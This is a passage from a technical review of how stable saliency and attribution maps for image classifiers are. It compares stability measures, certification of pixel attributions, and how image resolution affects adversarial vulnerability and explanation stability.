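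Kiourti and colleagues then compared accurate networks with badly trained ones, such as two CIFAR-10 networks with 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accuracy. An older measure, based on nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients as the least stable method on the accurate network but the fourth most stable on the other. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both, which they take as a sign that it isolates the effect of the explanation method. But it uses the distance between unscaled maps, so a method whose scores are always small would rank well on any network. Their definition of "nearly the same" is also loose, because it lets the class score differ by up to 5, which can change the odds of the predicted class by a factor of nearly 150.

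Another remedy is to divide the change in the map by the change in the network's outputs instead of the change in the image. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* used this kind of measure and found that adversarial training made maps less stable. For plain gradients on pictures of clothing, the figure rose from 11.03 to 13.12, where lower means more stable. Part of this rise may come from the division itself, because adversarial training makes a network's outputs change less, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result. Smoothing the internal feature maps brought the figure down to 11.77. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the figure from 2.33 to 2.55, and smoothing lowered it only to 2.54.

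### When a shift of one pixel counts as a miss

If every highlighted dot in a map moved one pixel to the right, a person would see no difference, but the overlap between the old and new top pixels could fall to zero. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual measures therefore exaggerate instability. They instead count a top pixel as a match if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. When they compared Integrated Gradients maps from before and after a chosen change to MNIST images, allowing a one-pixel shift raised the agreement from about 40 to over 90 per cent.

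They also applied random changes to ImageNet photographs and explained two versions of ResNet50:

| Training | Method | Exact overlap | Within 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pixel gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Standard | DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Standard | Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial | Pixel gradient | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Adversarial | Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.73 |

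These gains are less impressive than they look, because a more tolerant measure also finds more matches by chance. Allowing 3 pixels in each direction puts a 7×7 window around every top pixel. If 1,000 top pixels lie scattered at random over a 224×224 image, their windows cover a share of about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{49}{50{,}176}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.62$$

so two unrelated maps would score 0.62. On the standard network, the tolerant score of 0.71 for Integrated Gradients is about 24 per cent of the way from there to perfect agreement. The exact score of 0.26 is about 25 per cent of the way from its own chance level of 0.02. By this reckoning, the tolerance made no difference for Integrated Gradients, and only a modest one for the other two methods. In real maps the top pixels tend to cluster, which lowers the chance level, so some of the improvement may still be genuine. The MNIST result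 is harder to dismiss. There, the top 100 pixels with their 3×3 windows could cover at most the whole image, but pixels scattered at random would cover only about 70 per cent of it.

In the table, adversarial training made DeepLIFT's maps much more stable on ImageNet, but it made the other two methods' maps less stable by exact overlap. Kamath and colleagues found a clear benefit only on smaller datasets.

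They also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after a change, and report that 70 per cent of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure. They counted an answer as agreement if the person saw no difference, found both maps relevant to the picture, or preferred the map of the altered picture. Only a preference for the original map counted as disagreement, so the survey adds little support for the measure.

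### Small scores can pass for stable ones

The problem of scale has a large effect on recent results. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six attribution methods on six ImageNet networks, including three vision transformers. For each of 100 images, they tried 50 random changes of up to 0.1 per value and recorded the worst. They report the local Lipschitz estimate alongside a relative measure, which divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the image. These are some of the results for ResNet101, where lower is more stable:

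| Method | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative measure |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0307 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| Their new method, ERIG | 0.0000038 | 1.07 |

SmoothGrad is five times as stable as Integrated Gradients by the Lipschitz estimate, but less than a third as stable by the relative measure. A relative value of 102.3 means that the map changes by about 102 per cent of its own size for every 1 per cent change in the image. SmoothGrad was more stable by both measures on four of the other five networks.

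ERIG follows the same path from baseline to image as Integrated Gradients. At each step it takes the change in the class score and divides it among the pixels, giving pixel $i$ the share

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\tau$ a setting. The shares add up to 1 and stay nearly equal unless some gradients are large, so with 150,528 values, most scores are tiny. That helps to explain why ERIG beats Integrated Gradients by a factor of about 8,000 on the Lipschitz estimate but only 28 on the relative measure. The smaller figure is still a large improvement.

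With a very large $\tau$, every pixel would get the same share, so the map would be almost perfectly stable but would not show which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues therefore chose $\tau = 3$, at which ERIG did about as well as the best competing methods in tests that reveal or remove pixels in order of attribution. In a comparison by Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful.

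Random changes understate the worst case here too. When Myana and colleagues searched for damaging changes of the same maximum size, the Integrated Gradients map moved up to 1.8 to 3.7 times as much as it did under random changes, depending on the network. ERIG remained the most stable of the three methods they could test this way. Even the random test requires a million gradient computations per method and network, because it makes 50 changes to each of 100 images and takes 200 steps along the path for each change.

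### Certifying individual pixels

A search can show that a map is unstable, but failing to find a damaging change does not prove that none exists. Anani and colleagues offer a guarantee for individual pixels, which works with any attribution method:

1. Sparsify the map by marking the top $K$ per cent of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. They used values of $K$ from 5 to 50.
2. Smooth it by adding fresh Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the image and computing a sparsified map for each.
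3. Let the 100 maps vote on each pixel.
4. Certify the pixel as important or unimportant if a statistical test shows that one side would win more than 75 per cent of all possible votes. Otherwise, abstain.

The guarantee works because a slightly altered image has almost the same cloud of noisy copies as the original. If a side wins a share $p$ of the votes for the original, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, its share for an image at distance $r$ is at least

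$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and $p = 0.75$, the limit is 0.10. Within that distance no alteration, however cleverly chosen, can reverse the vote, apart from a 0.1 per cent risk that the sample of 100 was misleading.

The distance is small. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of one brightness step in about 650 of the 150,528 values. The random changes of 8 steps in the experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues move the image about 120 times as far. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so the map of a single image can still change.

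Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on 100 images and five ImageNet classifiers: three residual networks, VGG-11 and a vision transformer. In pixel-level maps, RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by LRP. Plain gradients, Guided Backprop, gradient×input and Integrated Gradients had almost none. The basic form of LRP reduces to gradient×input on ReLU networks, but the version tested used different rules, which in most convolutional layers pass relevance back only through positive contributions.

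All methods did better when the researchers computed the map at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged it to the size of the image. This suggests that coarser maps are more stable. But plain gradients and Guided Backprop had the most certified pixels at this layer of the convolutional networks only because they produced nearly the same grid for every image. In a test with four pictures side by side, their certified pixels were no more likely than chance to fall on the right picture. For RISE, LRP and occlusion, nearly all certified pixels fell on the right picture when only the top 10 per cent of pixels counted as important. Deleting the pixels certified for RISE and LRP also reduced the network's confidence fastest, so stability did not make these two methods less faithful.

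The main cost is that every certified map requires 100 ordinary ones. The number of times the network has to run therefore depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Runs for one map | Runs for one certified map |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 1 (forward and backward) | 100 |
| Occlusion, 16×16 square moved 8 pixels at a time | 729 | 72,900 |
| RISE, 6,000 random masks | 6,000 | 600,000 |

For RISE, the most stable method, certifying 100 images on one network takes 60 million runs, which is why the researchers used only 100 images.

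A stricter vote would extend the guarantee to larger changes, but it needs more copies. Raising the threshold from 75 to 95 per cent left no method with any certified pixels. Even a unanimous vote is not enough at that threshold, because a side with a true share of 95 per cent would win all 100 votes with probability $0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$, and the test allows a risk of only 0.001. Adding more noise also extends the guarantee, but for most methods it left fewer pixels certified.

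## How the number of pixels magnifies the instability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer little evidence that explanations become less robust as the number of inputs grows, but there is a simple argument for it. If someone changes every pixel value by the same amount, too small to see, the combined effect can be greater in a larger image. This explains much of why predictions are fragile. Extending the argument to explanations takes another step, which works only for some networks.

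### Small changes that add up

Suppose each of the $d$ values in an image moves up or down by $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean distance between the old image and the new one is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so it grows with $d$ even though no single change gets bigger.

A neuron that sees the whole image computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. To move this sum as far as possible, someone would raise the values with positive weights and lower the values with negative weights. All the effects then have the same sign, and the sum moves by

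$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| \approx 0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The approximation assumes that $w$ has length 1 and that its entries are normally distributed. If pixels are raised or lowered at random instead, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by only $\varepsilon$, regardless of image size.

For a change of one brightness step, $\varepsilon = 1/255$, this gives:

| Image | $d$ | Distance moved | Change in $w \cdot x$, matching signs | Change in $w \cdot x$, random signs |
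|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28, grey | 784 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.004 |
| 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1.52 | 1.2 | 0.004 |

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and random weights like these, $w \cdot x$ is usually below 1. At 224×224, changing every pixel by one brightness step can therefore shift $w \cdot x$ by more than its original value, but only if the signs of the changes match those of the weights. Random camera noise has practically no chance of matching them.

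The pattern of the weights matters too. Suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a $b \times b$ block, and a neuron whose weight vector has length 1 gives every copy in a block the same weight. Its responses to the picture and to a change that matches the signs of its weights both grow by a factor of $b$, so the change is no more disruptive than in the small image. The harmful growth with $\sqrt{d}$ appears when the weights within a block vary independently, because they then largely cancel on the picture, where all the copies are equal, but not on a change that matches their signs.

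### From the score to the heatmap

Ghorbani and colleagues apply this arithmetic to gradient maps. A small change $\delta$ in the image changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Each entry of $H$ gives the rate at which one pixel's gradient changes as another pixel's value changes. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the map never changes. The simplest model in which it can change is a single neuron, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, with a curved activation function $g$. The gradient for pixel $i$ then changes, relative to its original size, by

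$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

If $\delta$ matches the signs of the weights, $w \cdot \delta$ is about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the effect can be substantial for a high-dimensional input.

But the right-hand side is the same for every pixel. All the gradients grow or shrink by the same factor, so the heatmap gets brighter or dimmer but the pixels' ranking stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled the maps in their experiments to ignore such changes. By that standard, the one-neuron model's map is stable at any image size.

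Two neurons are enough to show this. One has weights only on the left half of the image, the other has weights only on the right half, and each weight vector has length 1. The score is $S = g(z_1) + g(z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the neurons' weighted sums and $g$ is softplus. If both sums are 0 for the original image, each half gets 50 per cent of the total absolute gradient.

Now change every value by one brightness step, with signs that raise $z_1$ and lower $z_2$. Each neuron sees $d/2$ values, so each sum moves by $a = 0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d/2}$, and the left half's share of the map becomes

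$$\frac{g'(a)}{g'(a) + g'(-a)} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

The share rises from 50 to 53 per cent at $d = 3{,}072$, where $a$ is 0.12, and from 50 to 70 per cent at $d = 150{,}528$, where $a$ is 0.86. In the larger image, the score rises from 1.39 to 1.57, whereas a change of the same size aimed at raising the score would have brought it to 2.42. A map can therefore shift a lot while the score moves much less, and it shifts more in the larger image.

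Ghorbani and colleagues analyse a similar network with any number of hidden neurons whose weight vectors are at right angles. The map changes most when the change to the image targets the single neuron with the strongest curvature, while the score changes fastest along a mixture of all the neurons' weights. They also measured the angle between these two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and describe them as orthogonal. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly at right angles.

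The Hessian argument does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because their gradients change only in jumps. To search for image changes that disrupt explanations, Ghorbani and colleagues temporarily replaced ReLU with softplus. The changes they found also disrupted the original network's explanations.

### Why random noise disturbs the map as well

None of this explains the large effect of random noise in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments. In the two-neuron model, the same noise of 8 brightness steps would typically change the left half's share by about half a percentage point at any resolution.

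The two-neuron model is probably misleading here because it has so few sensitive directions. If each value changes independently by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, the average squared distance that the gradient moves is

$$\varepsilon^2 \sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the amounts by which the score curves along its $d$ principal directions. A change of the same length aimed entirely at the most curved direction moves the gradient by $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\max|\lambda_i|$. If the score curves equally in $r$ directions and not at all in the others, random noise does $\sqrt{r/d}$ times as much damage as the worst change. For a single neuron and a 224×224 photograph, that is 1/388. If the score curves in half of all directions, it is 71 per cent.

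Real networks have a huge number of units, each with its own weights, so random noise is very likely to fall partly along some sensitive direction. Max-pooling adds to the instability because, when two neighbouring values are almost equal, slight noise can change which one is larger and so move the gradient to the other position. That would reorder the top pixels without changing the map's broad shape, which is what Ghorbani and colleagues saw. This explanation doesn't depend on the image having many pixels, so the random-noise result is poor evidence that dimension causes the instability.

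### Gradients that grow with the image

The best evidence on dimension concerns predictions and comes from Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They study the gradient of the loss. Training minimises the loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. An attacker who can change every input value by $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. Ian Goodfellow's group had earlier predicted that this sum would grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a neuron with more inputs normally starts with smaller weights, which reduces the growth to $\sqrt{d}$.

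They prove this for whole networks with random starting weights, by counting paths. The usual starting weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron, and about half of the ReLU units are on. The factors of 2 and ½ cancel. On average, the squared gradient of a class score with respect to one pixel value is then equal to a probability. Imagine a walk that starts at the class score and steps back through the network, choosing one of the current neuron's inputs at random each time. The average squared gradient is the chance that this walk ends at that pixel value. The walk has to end somewhere, so the probabilities add up to 1, and each is $1/d$ if every pixel connects to the output in the same way. It follows that

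- a typical gradient has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$,
- the length of the whole gradient does not depend on $d$,
- the sum of the absolute gradients grows as $\sqrt{d}$.

The result does not depend on the number of layers or their widths. The proof assumes that weights in different layers are independent and that ReLU units are on or off independently of the weights. It covers fully connected and convolutional networks, including those with strides, but not residual networks. The independence assumptions fail once a network is trained, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks.

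In one experiment, researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds input values but no information. For each size, they trained networks with eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. In the larger images, they spaced out the inputs to each filter so that it covered the same part of the picture as in the smaller ones. Going from 32 to 256 pixels a side multiplies the number of input values, $d$, by 64 and $\sqrt{d}$ by 8.

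On test images, the summed gradient did grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks became easier to fool, but their accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on image size. The attacks used to measure vulnerability changed each pixel value by at most 0.08 per cent of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness step.

Adversarial training reduced the growth with image size, and eliminated it when the training was strong enough. Accuracy hardly changed until about the strength at which the dependence on size was nearly gone, and then began to fall. The networks then behaved as if they had shrunk the images back to 32×32 before classifying them. Extra pixels therefore do not necessarily make a network fragile, but ordinary training does not teach it to ignore the degrees of freedom they add.

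On the training images, the gradients shrank during training until they no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training, but on test images they grew. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial gradients outside the images they trained on. If that is right, part of the heatmap for a new photograph may be left over from the random starting weights.

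Average-pooling should help, because it uses small fixed weights instead of random ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that if a network at its starting weights shrinks the image only by average-pooling, down to a single position, its gradients no longer grow with $d$. In trained CIFAR-10 networks, replacing strides or max-pooling with average-pooling did make predictions more robust, but by less than the theory predicted. The same replacement reduced the fine grain in gradient maps in the pooling experiments described earlier.

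Copied pixels are artificial, so the researchers repeated the test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, shrinking them from 256×256 to smaller sizes. Vulnerability again increased with image size. But this time, adversarial training on the full-sized photographs gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on the shrunken ones, so extra pixels can be useful when they carry real detail.

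### Large gradients need not be unstable gradients

These results show how far the score or loss can move. The stability of a gradient map depends instead on how much the gradient changes between two similar images. For example, a linear model's summed gradient can grow as $\sqrt{d}$, which makes its predictions easier to attack in larger images, but its gradient map is the same for every image.

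The two can also come apart in a model that isn't linear. Suppose that a network cuts the image into 4×4 colour patches of 48 values and has one neuron per patch, with weights of length 1. To get the class score, it adds up the $N$ neurons' outputs, each multiplied by $+1/\sqrt{N}$ or $-1/\sqrt{N}$, which keeps the length of the gradient about the same as the image grows. If every neuron's activation function has a slope of about ½, a change of one brightness step can move the score by

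$$\tfrac12 \times 0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

or 0.09 at $d = 3{,}072$ and 0.6 at $d = 150{,}528$. But each neuron sees only 48 values, so its weighted sum moves by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{48} \approx 0.02$ in either image. The gradient in each patch changes by the same proportion at both sizes. This network's predictions become more fragile with $\sqrt{d}$ and its explanations do not.

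The two-neuron model gave the opposite result because each of its neurons takes half the image as input, whatever the image's size. A deep convolutional network lies between these cases. Its first layer works on small patches, while neurons in later layers respond to large parts of the image. Extending the $\sqrt{d}$ result to explanations would require showing that the relative change in the gradient also grows with $d$ in such networks, which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do not set out to do.

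### Guarantees with and without $\sqrt{d}$

Some researchers have proved limits on how far an explanation can move, and $d$ appears in some of these limits but not in others. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, consider classifiers whose score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between images. If two images are a distance $r$ apart, the SHAP maps differ by at most

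$$2\,d^{1/p}\,L\,r$$

where $p$ sets how to measure distance. For ordinary distance $p$ is 2, so the factor is $\sqrt{d}$. The proof is short. SHAP averages differences between two outputs, each of which can move by $Lr$. A score can therefore move by $2Lr$, and if all $d$ scores do so at once, the map moves by $2\sqrt{d}\,Lr$. The same limit holds for methods that remove one feature at a time, and RISE has a limit half as large.

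If we instead measure distance as the largest change in any single value, $p$ is infinite and $d^{1/p}$ is 1. But $L$ then becomes the largest sum of absolute gradients, which can grow as $\sqrt{d}$, so the dependence on dimension has only moved from $d^{1/p}$ to $L$.

A growing upper limit does not show that the maps become less stable. For a linear model with hidden features set to zero, the SHAP score of pixel $i$ is $w_i x_i$, and the map can move by at most $Lr$, with no factor of $\sqrt{d}$. RISE, by contrast, scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that leave it visible, so most of each score comes from the other pixels. When the image changes, nearly all the scores move together, and the map can move by about $q\sqrt{d}\,Lr$, where $q$ is the fraction of pixels that a mask leaves visible. This growth with $\sqrt{d}$ is real, but it comes mainly from adding the same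 number to every pixel's score, which hardly affects their order.

This may explain why the results for RISE seem to conflict. Khan and colleagues found it to be the least stable of three methods on their datasets, although it has the lowest theoretical limit, but it was the most stable in the certification experiments described earlier, which used only the ranking of the pixels. In most cases, the stability Khan and colleagues measured was also well above the guaranteed minimum, and they say the limits could be tightened. When they trained a four-layer network with a constraint that lowered $L$, its explanations became more stable.

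*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit for SmoothGrad that does not depend on $d$. If $G$ is the largest length of the classifier's gradient and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, the stated limit is that the map changes by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs. The constant ½ is too small. For the one-input function $S = |x|$, the largest gradient is 1, but SmoothGrad's output changes at a rate of $0.8/\sigma$ at zero. The limit holds with 0.8 in place of ½, and it still does not depend on $d$.

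The $\sqrt{d}$ comes back when the change is fixed per value, because the distance is then $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. The limit becomes

$$0.8\,\frac{G\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and a change of one brightness step per pixel, the bound is $1.2\,G$ at $d = 3{,}072$ and $8.1\,G$ at $d = 150{,}528$. Two SmoothGrad maps can never differ by more than $2G$, since neither can be longer than $G$, so the guarantee is useless for this change at the larger size. SmoothGrad's guarantee depends on dimension if we fix the change per pixel, but not if we fix the total distance. For changes that people cannot see, fixing the change per pixel seems better, since a faint change to every pixel is about as hard to notice in a large picture as in a small one.

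The dimension $d$ also affects how many noisy copies an explanation needs. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME called C-LIME converge to the same map if both use the same Gaussian noise. C-LIME fits an ordinary linear model to the classifier's outputs, with one weight per input value. The number of copies sufficient to get close to the final map grows as $\ln d$ for SmoothGrad but as $d \ln d$ for C-LIME. Going from 3,072 to 150,528 input values raises SmoothGrad's number by at most about half and multiplies C-LIME's by at least 49. Both methods needed far fewer copies in practice. Grouping pixels lowers the effective number of inputs, and *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) proves that grouping also makes gradient maps less sensitive to the random choice of training images.

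### Pixel count, data or model

Researchers disagree about why predictions on larger images are easier to attack. Some attribute it to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where any region that fills at most half of the space has almost all of its points very close to its edge. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) applies this fact to the space of all possible images, presents the result as universal, and even explores what it implies for human vision. But almost all possible images look like random noise, so a result about typical ones may not hold for photographs.

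Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, take the distribution of real images into account. Suppose that a class's images have a probability density of at most $U$, where 1 means that they are spread evenly over all possible images, and that the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images to that class. Then a random image from the class is either already misclassified or within distance $r$ of a different prediction, with a probability of at least (after correcting a misprint in the exponent)

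$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}$$

For evenly spread images and $r = 1$, this is 99.3 per cent. A distance of 1 amounts to about 4.6 brightness steps per value at $d = 3{,}072$, but only 0.7 at $d = 150{,}528$. If photographs were spread out like static, larger ones would be impossible to protect.

In photographs, however, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, which makes $U$ enormous. To show the effect of this similarity, Shafahi and colleagues enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of copies. They prove that the best possible classifier for the large digits is exactly as robust, per pixel, as the best one for the small digits. A classifier for the small digits can handle the large ones if it first averages each block, which divides the length of any change by at least $b$.

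Ordinary training did not find such a classifier, and the networks became far easier to fool as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the distance needed to fool the network doubled each time the digits doubled in width, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072). The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of values.

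Simon-Gabriel and colleagues blame the classifier rather than the data. They argue that higher resolution ought to make an image easier to recognise, so if networks get worse, something must be wrong with them. Both groups found that ordinary training does worse than it has to on images enlarged by copying pixels, so they disagree less than it seems. Shafahi and colleagues base their case against the data on comparisons between different kinds of images, and experiments with copied pixels cannot test that argument.

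A larger experiment keeps the pictures the same and changes their real resolution. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 networks, each trained on pictures shrunk to a single size of 64, 128, 256 or 400 pixels a side. The datasets contained vegetable seeds, food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to one of ten generators. For each network, the researchers found the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

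Larger images were consistently easier to attack. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on generated pictures. The table gives the factor by which it fell between 64 and 400 pixels a side for some individual networks:

| Network | Food | AI-generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard training | 8 | 132 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training | 6 | 235 |
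| EfficientNet, standard training | 14 | 8 |
| CLIP with a small added classifier, standard training | 7 | 26 |

The entries vary widely, whereas the $\sqrt{d}$ arithmetic alone would make every one about 39, the ratio between the numbers of pixels. This suggests that the task and the network matter at least as much. The networks built on CLIP resize every image to 224×224 before processing it, so their input layer did not grow, yet larger originals still made them easier to fool. Shrinking a picture also removes fine detail, which telling image generators apart may depend on heavily. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect is stronger when a network relies on weak cues.

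Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the geometric theorems by fitting a box around the images of each class. The share of all possible images inside the box was $e^{-\lambda d}$, and the average $\lambda$ for seeds rose from 0.80 at 32×32 to 2.91 at 96×96, so classes become much more concentrated as resolution increases. At these values, the guaranteed probability of a successful attack in the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues falls below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing for these images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture causes the trend.

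The model seems to be the best-supported explanation for the instability. When the extra pixels are only copies, a network as robust as the small-image one has been shown to exist, and adversarial training comes close to finding it. When the extra pixels add real detail, nobody has shown that such a network exists, and the images themselves may be partly responsible.

### The missing experiment on explanations

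No published experiment appears to have varied resolution in this way and measured the stability of explanations. Ghorbani and colleagues come closest. They report that explanations of CIFAR-10 images were harder to disrupt than those of ImageNet photographs, which they say agrees with their analysis of dimension. But they used their own small network for CIFAR-10, with 73 per cent accuracy, and a ready-made SqueezeNet for ImageNet. They also compared the top 100 pixels for CIFAR-10 and the top 1,000 for ImageNet. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10 per cent of these top pixels on a CIFAR-10 image but only 2 per cent on an ImageNet photograph, so the comparison favoured the smaller images.

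*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) deals with part of this problem. It compares maps by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them, because this measure has the same range for any number of inputs. But it too uses a different network for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. The experiment with enlarged digits described earlier also changed the network, and it found that gradients were less well aligned with the tangent space, which is not the same as being less stable.

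A proper test could reuse the 2026 design, with the same pictures and the same type of network at every size. It would need to keep the change per pixel fixed, and to rescale the maps so that a general brightening does not count as instability. It should also shrink all the maps to a common grid before comparing them, because a one-pixel shift in a highlight is a smaller fraction of a larger picture's width.

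Running the test with both random and deliberately chosen changes would help to separate the possible causes. If the two-neuron model is roughly right, deliberate changes should do more damage as the resolution increases, while random ones should do about the same amount. If the patch model is more accurate, neither kind should do much more damage at higher resolutions. If the damage from random noise grew with resolution, that would suggest a cause that neither model includes.

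## Scoring pixels separately when they act together

Even a perfectly stable map would still give each pixel a single number, which cannot describe how pixels act in combination.

### Two opposite detectors with the same map

Suppose that a detector outputs 1 if 100 particular pixels are all bright, and 0 otherwise. When all 100 are bright, blacking out any one of them changes the output from 1 to 0. A second detector outputs 1 if at least one of the 100 pixels is bright, so blacking out any 99 of them leaves its output at 1.

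SHAP has to divide the output of 1 among the pixels. They are interchangeable, so each gets 0.01 from both detectors. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same result if we write the detectors as the smooth functions $\prod x_i$ and $1 - \prod (1 - x_i)$, because each pixel's attribution is then

$$\int_0^1 \alpha^{99}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^{99}\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{100}$$

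| Pixels blacked out | Sum of their scores | Real drop, all 100 needed | Real drop, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Single-pixel occlusion does distinguish the detectors, since it gives every pixel a score of 1 for the first detector and 0 for the second. But the first detector's scores add up to 100 when its output is only 1, and the second detector's scores wrongly suggest that no pixel matters.

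Neighbouring pixels in a photograph carry much the same information, so networks can weight them quite differently and still make the same predictions, as the two-pixel models showed earlier. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that some are linear functions of others, no complete ranking of them can be both faithful to each model and stable across equivalent models.

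### How large the error has to be

A theory of how badly separate scores must describe joint effects comes from You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*. They study networks that add up one term per feature, but the argument applies to any set of pixel scores for a fixed image. Let $\alpha_i$ be the score of pixel $i$, $x_S$ the image with only the pixels in the set $S$ visible, and $x_{\neg S}$ the image with those pixels hidden. The insertion and deletion errors for $S$ are

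$$\Big| f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Big| f(x) - f(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i \Big|$$

The researchers look for the scores that minimise the sum of the errors over all $2^d$ sets of pixels. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve when $d$ is small.

The deletion proof uses a detector that responds only when all $d$ pixels are visible, and gives a lower bound on the total error of any scores. This detector is too easy for insertion, because scores of zero are wrong only when every pixel is visible. The insertion proof therefore divides the pixels into three equal parts and uses the sum of two detectors, one that responds only when the first and second parts are visible and one that responds only when the second and third are. This also gives a lower bound on the total error.

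The theorems do not say how fast these bounds grow. That part is a conjecture, based on solving the programs for $d$ from 2 to 20 and fitting a curve to the results:

$$\text{deletion: } -1.03 + e^{-1.171 + 0.665d} \qquad \text{insertion: } 4.778 + e^{1.332 + 0.198d}$$

Weiqiu You and colleagues conclude that networks with one term per feature are fundamentally incapable of modelling high-dimensional data. But the number of feature sets, $2^d = e^{0.693d}$, grows faster than either curve for total error, so the average error per set falls as $d$ increases.

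For deletion with an even number of pixels $d$, the smallest possible total error is exactly $\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$, and giving every pixel a score of $2/d$ achieves it. The average error per set is then about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.25 for 10 pixels and 0.08 for 100. For insertion, scoring every pixel zero gives a total error of $2^{d/3+1}$. With 18 pixels, this is 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set.

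A low average error does not make scores of $2/d$ useful. The average is low because most sets contain about half the pixels, and the scores are accurate for sets of that size. With 100 pixels, they predict that hiding one pixel will lower the output by 0.02, when it actually lowers it by 1. They also add up to 2 for an output of 1. If the scores must add up to the output, as they do in SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the best choice is $1/d$ each, and the average deletion error stays near 0.5 however many pixels there are.

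The theory therefore supports the claim that separate scores cannot describe a joint effect, but not the claim that the typical error grows with dimension. In these examples, giving one score to each group of pixels that act together removes the error, which is why the researchers argue for building networks on feature groups.

### How many samples a pixel map needs

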